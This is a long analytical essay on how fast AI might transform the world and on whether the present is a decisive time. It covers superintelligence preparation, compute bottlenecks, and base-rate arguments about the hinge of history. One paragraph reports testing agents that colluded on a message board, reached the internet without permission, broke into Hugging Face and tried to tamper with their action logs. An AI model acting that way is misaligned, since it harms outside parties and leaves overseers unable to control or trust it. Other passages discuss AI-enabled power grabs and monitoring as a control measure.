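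The main objection is that commercial and military competition will determine AI's character, whatever anyone writes today. Companies will build what customers and armies want, and users who dislike an AI's scruples will retrain it, trick it or ignore its advice. MacAskill and Davidson agree that this leaves much less room for influence, but reply that the leading systems already differ in character and still succeed, so competition does not determine every trait. It has the least effect on behaviour in rare situations. No company will lose many customers over how its AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, yet that behaviour could decide how the crisis ends.

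They also expect early choices to affect later ones. People used to AI with ethical commitments may be horrified by a system without any, while those used to an obedient tool may resent one that refuses. Each generation of AI will also help develop the next, so some traits could carry over. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the present differences between AI systems show only that competition allows variety for now. Nobody has yet seen whether a trait chosen today would survive many generations of retraining.

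A good document may also fail to produce good behaviour. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation to test AI systems against their developers' own specifications. The wording can cause trouble too. Eckerström Liedholm warns against rigid rules, such as forbidding an AI to help plan any meal that includes meat. An AI that follows a rule when the results are clearly bad might learn the wrong lesson from it. He also worries about the opposite extreme, an AI that simply adds up welfare, because it might put the interests of vast numbers of tiny sea creatures ahead of human survival.

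This opportunity may also close early. Companies now have wide freedom to shape their AI's character, and the public has few firm expectations about it. Once AI could help overthrow a government, every government will have demands about whom AI obeys. MacAskill and Davidson want developers to work out terms that a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept, and to get those groups' agreement in advance. They call this "compromise alignment". Like a treaty between rivals, it depends on the veil of ignorance.

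### What superintelligence could solve later

Many people who expect superintelligence think most of this preparation is unnecessary. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and nothing else people have done will matter. If it is aligned, it will be far better than humans at solving whatever problems remain. On this view, people should work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

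MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can mostly be left until AI can work on them. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand helps only the patients who need them before then. The same applies to problems that will come late in a technology explosion and mainly need research. If AI eventually does this research a hundred times faster, it could do five years of work at today's pace in about 18 days. They therefore see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, though they would still like a few people to become experts in both.

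The argument for waiting fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. AI may become good enough at persuasion to damage public debate before it is good enough to help govern its own effects. Power grabs are a more dangerous case. An AI company's leaders or a head of state could use AI of only intermediate ability to take control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come earlier than the risk of AI seizing power on its own, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power. Even if the superintelligence that followed were perfectly aligned with the people who had seized control, they would have no reason to ask it to restore democracy.

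Leaving a problem to superintelligence also fails when the solution depends on something superintelligence cannot bring back. A superintelligent adviser could draft an excellent power-sharing treaty in seconds, but it could not restore the winner's earlier uncertainty about who would win the race. It might find better rules for space but be unable to persuade the countries that had gained most from the old ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also include the rights of digital minds among these problems. By default, digital minds would have no legal rights, and hardly anyone has considered what rights they should have. More rights are not always better, since some could make it easier for AI to take power from humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want research on these rights now, before people come to depend on digital workers and have a strong interest in the answer.

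Even for problems that can wait for superintelligence, someone has to make sure that decision-makers will be able to use it and willing to listen to it. In 2025, American and British officials in sensitive posts could not easily use the best AI available to the public. Writing new procurement rules, training staff and building trust would all take time. Leaders already tend to choose human advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and they might prefer an AI that flatters them. If only a few people had access to superintelligent advice, others would find it hard to hold them to account. During an intelligence explosion, getting useful help to decision-makers a few months sooner could mean they have it before a crisis instead of after.

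Sometimes the best preparation is to postpone a problem until better help is available. Nobody knows how to divide the galaxy fairly, and superintelligence might well find a better answer than any government could today. That answer would come too late if someone had already sent probes to other stars, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement to keep probes inside the solar system for now. Governments would have to make that agreement before anyone could send probes farther.

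## Why sceptics expect change to stay gradual

This preparation is urgent only if AI transforms the world within years. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that the transformation will take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to spread about as slowly as those technologies did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

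### From invention to wide use

*AI as Normal Technology* describes change in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws eventually change to make full use of them. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models were the invention, and AI code editors were the product. Some individuals now use these editors to create simple apps, and software tailored to each person may come last. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden advance in AI research need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

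Electrification is the sceptics' main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. An article from the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

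People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in tests by its developer, Epic, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that came too late to be useful. Self-driving cars improved by trial and error, as did AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours. The cars took over two decades because their errors could kill people.

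Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and using it a lot. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they added that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. They expect slow adoption to give institutions time to respond, as regulators did with new curbs on automated trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices.

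When asked what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be much like 2025. They don't expect self-improving AI to change this, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems are outside the systems themselves. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also denies that self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff, though it accepts that self-improvement is real. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

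Better models have not changed Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast of gradual change. In a post with three colleagues, they criticised Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, because the prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026). They nonetheless accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Their forecast depends on adoption, so the performance of new models neither confirms nor refutes it.

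The comparison with electrification is weakest for AI research. Electricity had to spread through thousands of factories, but a few companies can automate AI research using systems they build themselves. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% in sixteen months. An intelligence explosion could happen before hospitals and law firms change how they work.

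### The slowest step

Economists have a separate argument for gradual change, which applies even if everyone adopts AI at once. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of experiment. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous but the experiment still takes 10 days, the project runs ten times faster, and better AI cannot speed it up further. Most of the gain comes from the first improvements in thinking speed. Thinking ten times faster shortens the project to 19 days, and thinking a hundred times faster shortens it to 10.9.

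In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad applies this arithmetic to self-improving AI. He points out that improving computers involves mining, building factories and generating electricity as well as writing better software. If even one necessary process is hard to speed up, it can delay all the others.

For the economy as a whole, economists call such steps "weak links". Software makes up about 2% of American output. If nothing else improved and software could not replace other work, an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used a model of this kind to study past growth and what AI might add to it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two forecasts from their paper, that AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth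 explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

The slowest-step argument implies a limit on the speed-up, but that limit may be high. If 10% of the work resists automation, progress could still speed up by up to tenfold, enough to fit a century of progress into a decade and produce a technology explosion. If half the work resists, the speed can at most double, and a decade brings at most 20 years of progress. The dispute is therefore about how much of the work resists automation, and nobody has measured that well. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which parts of AI research will stay hard to automate, or how much those parts would hold back the rest.

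The share of work that stays slow can also shrink. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the standard reply that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Automating the first half of a process at most doubles its speed, but going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from ten times the original speed to a hundred times. Growth could therefore look ordinary until automation was nearly complete, so today's ordinary growth is weak evidence about growth afterwards. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that the large gains come only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, but he expects that to take a long time.

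### Experiments, waiting and permission

Some steps take time even if a machine does them. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new knowledge about people and societies to require such tests, whether of drugs or economic policies. They think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers quickly scale up experiments on people.

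MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields needing few experiments can make up for the slow ones. This argument is stronger for software flaws, where an idea can be tested in seconds, than for pathogens or nanotechnology, where a design eventually has to be made to see whether it works.

AI could also get more out of existing equipment by running it for longer and choosing experiments better. Running a laboratory day and night instead of 40 hours a week would quadruple its output without any new instruments. If a team usually has to try five ideas to find one that works, and AI can pick the right one first, the team needs one experiment instead of five. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed.

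Robots could work in laboratories overnight and eventually build more laboratories. But people have to build the robots first, so robots would probably help later than better planning would. More laboratories also cannot shorten an experiment that has to run for a fixed time.

Trammell illustrates his limit on parallel research with a robot factory. Even if the factory hired every engineer alive, it would not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. An accurate simulator of the production line, an example of what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", would let the engineers test many changes at once. AI companies already have a version of this technology in software that coordinates teams of agents.

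Whether AI research accelerates without limit then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual models of an intelligence explosion still apply. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, a slower explosion still happens. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate forever. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case is most likely. He still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, partly because AI systems can share notes and code without years of training.

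Training is the main unavoidable delay in AI research, since a single run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the delay by improving a model they have already trained or finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues are unsure how much either approach can help.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulation to keep slowing the use of AI in medicine and other high-stakes fields. They cite American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of how long institutions can put off modernising. However, most of these rules apply to products that companies sell or use on the public. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not properly cover this use or do not specify what companies must report. Regulation could therefore delay the medical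 benefits of an intelligence explosion by years without slowing the explosion itself.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Computing power is the main bottleneck for an explosion driven by software alone. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments. If automation multiplied the number of researchers without adding computers, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a computer to become available.

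In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, each extra researcher helps less and less, and total research effort cannot rise above a fixed limit unless computing power also grows.

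The table applies their formula to a company whose computing power stays the same. It weights researchers and computing power equally and sets today's research effort to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times as many researchers | Effort with 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as a project in which half the time cannot be shortened. Whitfill and Wu calculate that if the elasticity is below 1, a software-only explosion could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers would set one off. They find this fairly implausible.

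The data come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The simpler of two models gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computers can easily replace each other. The other model accounts for realistic experiments needing more computing power as AI systems grow. It counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

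The two results point to opposite conclusions, and neither is secure. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and the pessimistic model depends on that number. The optimistic result fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

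People who expect an explosion reply that small experiments can stand in for large ones. AI researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a single improvement in prediction gives only a one-time boost. To remove the bottleneck, predictions would have to keep improving as models grew.

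A shortage of computing power would lengthen takeoff more than it would delay its start. Companies are still adding computers quickly, so research would continue to speed up, but only as fast as the new machines allowed. The slower takeoff could give governments several years, instead of several months, to react to automated AI research.

### Thorstad on the singularity

Thorstad disputes the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This is a stronger claim than most of those used to argue for a short window. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have not provided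 it.

He warns against assuming that a fast trend will continue indefinitely. In 1960 a well-known model of population growth implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and there are now about eight billion. He expects AI progress to slow as good ideas become harder to find, an effect economists already include in the idea production function. This effect can be strong. In drug research, each billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

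Thorstad also denies that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites evidence that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power produced only steady gains in performance. But this pattern depends on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so if a program gains 400 points every few years, those odds grow exponentially.

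Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is more persuasive. Chalmers argued that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably let AI design successors that improved on it by more than 10%. His evidence was that Alan Turing helped invent the computer despite being, in Chalmers's view, only slightly better at design than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to AI research at least draw on years of data.

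Thorstad's objections count mainly against scenarios in which one AI system overtakes everyone else within days or months. Even if he is right, the window could be short, because the tenfold speed-up that worries Ord would not require a singularity.

### Slow growth and early danger

A technology can be dangerous long before it is economically important. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities within a month of the first atomic test in July 1945, nine years before any nuclear power station supplied electricity to a grid. Attackers can use a technology without redesigning factories, retraining staff or waiting for their competitors to follow. So forecasts of 4% more output by 2040, and most of the history of electricity and steam, are about how soon AI will make people richer and don't settle how soon it will become dangerous.

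Both groups of sceptics accept at least part of this. Jones writes that weak links "may actually speed up the risks", because damaging a single link can break the chain. His example is someone using AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument about slow adoption was about jobs and the economy. Their view of deliberate misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

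Bottlenecks in research affect the length of the window more directly. If scarce computing power or a long series of experiments delays a dangerous system, everyone has more time to prepare for it. The physical work needed to make a biological weapon also allows more time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

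Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that people can control powerful AI without first solving alignment, which would lengthen the window. Organisations can monitor AI systems, limit what they can access, and give them important work only after they have done well at less important work. In their 2025 essay, they wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. They left military AI out of their analysis, so the essay offers little reassurance about autonomous weapons or an arms race.

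An incident in July 2026 is evidence against that confidence. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This happened during testing, before any customer had adopted anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation and monitoring would have stopped the agents, but OpenAI had strong reasons to isolate them and still failed.

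Kapoor and Narayanan put most of their hopes for countering misuse in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Freely available programs have for years been able to find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them to fix their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that adapting can be painful, as it was in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds brought down some of the largest shopping sites and search engines. They also think that restricting access to AI models would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

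Slow institutions make that timetable harder to meet. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and improving their security would require legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American government is good at any of these. If hospitals take decades to adopt AI for medicine, they may also be slow to adopt it for defence, while attackers need to wait only a few months for a new capability to become public.

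## Whether we are likely to live at so decisive a time

Even someone who expects rapid AI progress has a reason to doubt that the window is short. If humanity lasts for millions of years, it would be a strange coincidence for the decisive moment to fall within the lifetimes of the people now writing about it. In 2019, MacAskill thought this made it very unlikely that we live at the hinge of history, but by 2025 he had largely changed his mind.

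### The base-rate argument

MacAskill tests a strong version of the claim, that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He uses "influential" in a technical sense, to mean the expected good that direct spending does, and suggests reading "among the most influential" as "in the top million".

He sets the starting probability, or prior, with the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this assumption, people should reason, before considering any evidence about themselves, as if they were a random pick from everyone who will ever live. The same rule applies to smaller groups. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot should start by assuming a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest.

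If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being in the top million is one in 100 million. The 100 trillion is a cautious figure, since one billion people per century for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable comes to 10,000 trillion. If people also settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion, and the prior chance would fall to one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row.

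Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The Bayes factor measures how strong evidence is by how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. Statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive", and a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a factor of about three. MacAskill saw no reason to give the arguments for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in much more weight than such a trial, because the arguments were informal, mostly did not rest on data or well-understood mechanisms, and had been examined by few outside critics.

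An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), estimates the Bayes factor directly. People at the real hinge of history would surely see signs of it, but people at other times might have seen them too, such as the early Christians, the reformers of the sixteenth century or those who fought in the world wars. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his king that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If only one of the past hundred centuries looked this decisive to the people living in it, the signs are about 100 times as likely at the real hinge as at any other time. A Bayes factor of 100 would raise the post's prior of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. MacAskill's own overall estimate of the probability that we live at the most influential time was between 0.1% and 1%.

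He also finds the conclusion "fishy", which is different from improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10⁶⁸, but a jumbled order makes nobody suspicious. If the cards come out in perfect order, the dealer probably forgot to shuffle. Even if dealers forget only once in a million times, that is a far better explanation than luck. Similarly, if we seem to live at the hinge of history, it is more likely that we have made a mistake than that we really do. Present events are easier to picture than future ones, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to believe the risk is high. People have also overestimated the dangers of past technologies, such as trains and bicycles.

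(MacAskill mentions a more exotic explanation, that we are in a simulation run by descendants who like to study crucial periods. He prefers to suspect the arguments.)

### Whether being early counts

Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that the prior is wrong. If humanity dies out or locks in its values in one century, no later century can be the decisive one. The prior should therefore give early centuries a higher probability of being decisive than late ones.

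Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has not happened in n periods, its chance of happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century would be one in 2,002. Ord prefers to measure history in lives rather than years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. He also gave a more cautious version of the rule that halves these figures. Starting from either 5% or 2.5%, quite ordinary evidence could bring the probability above 10%.

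MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first human would have had to assume a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she expected billions of successors. The result also depends on where the count begins. Counting from the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, gives a chance of 22% instead of one in 2,002. The rule also implies that the decisive event should have happened long ago, since it gives only a one in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without it.

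Ord accepted that the rule does not suit strength or beauty, where an early record-holder does not prevent a later one. He thought MacAskill's prior had a worse problem, because it made extinction or permanent lock-in next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at evidence about weapons or laboratories. This is a good objection, because the prior is low on the assumption that the future will be vast, and the two men disagree partly about whether it will be.

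MacAskill and Ord disagree less than it appears from their numbers. MacAskill agrees that people who live early, while the population is small, have more influence. He treats this as evidence for updating a uniform prior, while Ord builds it into the prior, and MacAskill accepts that either approach is reasonable. Another commenter averaged over many simple patterns that influence might follow through history. He or she put the chance that the most influential moment has already passed at more than 50%, and the chance that it falls in the next ten centuries at 2%. Donors can only affect the future, so the relevant figure for them is the next ten centuries' share of the remaining probability, which is a little over 4%.

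Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to the claim itself. Parfit called our time the hinge of history because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live after us, so it can be true only if humanity survives. Anyone who knew it was true would therefore have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction.

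Mogensen suggests claiming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for a real chance that the number is small. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or yet to be born. The chance of being in the top million is 1/N, so the prior is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, and short futures dominate that average. A 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last would alone contribute 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

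One in 77,000 is still low, but it applies to a randomly chosen individual, whereas a donor wants to know which time is most influential. If this generation is the last, no later time can be more influential than the present. A 10% chance that this generation is the last therefore gives at least a 10% chance that the present is the most influential time left.

Mogensen's correction does not raise the probability of the claim MacAskill is arguing against. Few of those who say we live at the hinge of history think extinction is nearly certain. Ord, for example, gives humanity about a five in six chance of getting through the century. If it does, and a vast future follows, he would still say that the people alive now were exceptionally influential. MacAskill made clear in a correction he added in 2020 that his low prior applies to this combined claim, that the future is enormous *and* that this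 century is the most influential.

Mogensen also doubts that donors can use influentialness to decide whether to wait. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investing but seems to count shaping a society's values as spending, and the boundary between the two is unclear. Even if it were clear, an increase in the good done by spending would be no reason to wait if the good done by investing had increased just as fast.

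### The next thousand years

Greg Lewis pointed out to MacAskill that a donor deciding whether to wait only needs to compare the present with times the money could reach, perhaps the next thousand years, rather than with the whole future. Even a thousand years may overestimate the money's reach, because at Trammell's tentative failure rate of 0.5% a year, a fund has less than a 1% chance of lasting that long.

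If each of the next ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 10% chance, the threshold MacAskill used in 2019 for taking the claim seriously. The table compares this with the other starting points, and its last column gives the Bayes factor each needs to reach 10%, to one significant figure.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| You are in the top million of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
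| You are in the top million of those alive or still to come, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | 1 in 77,000 | 9,000 |
| A one-off decisive event happens this century, counting centuries (Ord) | 1 in 2,000 | 200 |
| The same event, counting lives (Ord) | 1 in 20 | 2 |
| This is the most influential of the next hundred decades | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| This is the most influential of the next ten centuries | 1 in 10 | none |

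The amount of evidence required varies by a factor of millions depending on the claim. For the decision donors face, the base-rate argument justifies some caution but is far too weak to rule out an urgent view.

MacAskill agrees that the claim about a thousand years is far more plausible than the original, but he thinks it is harder to support. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, and each person holds a larger share of total resources than they would in a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Both facts make our time unusual in a long history, but they will probably still be true in 2300. He adds that a donor should not ignore the years beyond the next thousand. A fund that lasted that long might own much of the world, so even a tiny chance of surviving that long could have great expected value.

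### Growth that cannot last

Rapid economic growth also sets our time apart. The world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2% a year, it would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger in 10,000 years. MacAskill, who credits the argument to Hanson, calculates that this would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. That is not believable, so growth at anything like the present rate has to end within 10,000 years.

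He considers this the strongest argument for thinking that our time is unusually influential. If a few inventions will decide how the future goes, people are most likely to discover them during a period of rapid invention. Anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. If all periods in a billion-year future were equally likely to be the most influential, that chance would be one in 100,000.

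Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* makes the same argument with slightly different numbers. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and the galaxy probably has fewer atoms than that. He concludes that growth will eventually slow down or collapse, or will speed up sharply and reach its limits much sooner. This is the first step in his case that we live in a remarkable century, not only a remarkable era.

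A common response to Karnofsky was that he should call back in a few thousand years. He answered it in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, where he described trying to see history as an observer billions of years old would. To such an observer, today's growth has only just begun. This is a fair reason to call the era remarkable, but the objection still holds for this century. If MacAskill's 10% is spread evenly over the hundred centuries in 10,000 years, this century gets 0.1% and this decade 0.01%.

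The growth limit also leaves open how growth will end. *This Can Go On, Pt. 1* considers growth of 0.17% a year, which could continue for another 25,000 years if supporting an economy the size of today's takes as many atoms as there are in all human bodies. That rate is about a twelfth of the present 2%, so growth would still have to slow, but it could do so over centuries without an explosion or a crash.

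Fast growth might even reduce what longtermists can achieve. MacAskill points out that their advantage is being willing to fund projects that produce benefits far in the future, and such projects are harder to plan when technology keeps changing the world unpredictably.

### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He described his earlier argument as an "outside view", which expects broad historical trends to continue. An "inside view" tries to work out what is driving events, and sometimes implies that those trends will break. In January 2020, for example, the outside view suggested that the coming year would be much like the last, but anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that it would be different.

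He had been informally comparing the two approaches since he wrote the essay. The inside view, as practised by certain people in his circles, had been right about Covid-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some of those people had bet their own money on such views and earned far more than the market.

This record is modest evidence against the assumption behind the "fishy" argument, that we have no reason to trust our judgement about such things. MacAskill wished he had kept score more formally, and he named successes without counting failures. The forecasts also covered months or years, and correctly predicting how a virus will spread by the summer does not show much skill at identifying the most influential century in a billion years.

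The evidence about AI has changed more. MacAskill complained in his chapter that the arguments for a decisive century used no data and generally didn't extrapolate trends. By 2025, trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency were well documented, and AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. These data help estimate how soon AI can take over research, but they don't show whether that will be the most influential event in history or one of several on the scale of the industrial revolution.

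His last reason is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the world economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He expects this to bring unusually rapid progress towards AGI over the next five to ten years. The argument has the same form as the one about growth and atoms, but the limit is much closer. Spending that starts at 1% of the world economy and doubles every year would exceed the entire economy after seven years, so the doubling has to stop before then.

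Unlike the growth limit, this argument applies specifically to the present decade. It depends on more money and computing power being able to produce AGI. If AGI needs ideas that money cannot speed up, the decade is less special. If the rapid growth in investment ends without AGI, progress would probably slow and the window would be longer than MacAskill now fears.

He volunteered that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his views and tend to rely on the outside view. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group has a track record on questions that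 take most of a century to resolve.

### What a dangerous future is worth

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that if existential risk is as high as Ord thinks, this does not strengthen the case for reducing it, and may well weaken it, unless the danger will soon pass.

He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future, W, is then

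W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

The total, W, can be found without adding up each century. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces a future exactly like the one it faces now, which is also worth W. So W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity is then certain to get v + W, where before it had only a 1 − r chance of it, so the gain is r(v + W). Since v + W equals v/r, the gain is v, the value of one extra century, however high the risk was.

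With Ord's risk of one in six, the future is worth five centuries of human life, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to six. With a risk of 0.1%, the value rises from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk means more danger to remove but also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but far less than the astronomical values longtermists often cite. A project that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, which might be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

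*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, considers several ways to defend the higher figure. Future centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 500 centuries like our own when the risk is 0.02%, but only half a century when it is 20%. A more ambitious project might cut the risk by a tenth in every century, but in the original model, with a risk of 20%, even that is worth only about 0.56 of a century.

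The model also shows how much some famous estimates depend on unstated assumptions. Bostrom argued that if humanity could otherwise last a billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this reduction is in the total risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is roughly 90,000 times higher.

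### Why a short time of perils helps

The gain is much larger if the risk is r this century and then falls permanently to a much lower level, s. If humanity survives this century, this century and all later ones are together worth v/s. Removing this century's risk therefore gains r × v/s. If r is 20% and s is 0.1%, the gain is worth 200 centuries instead of one.

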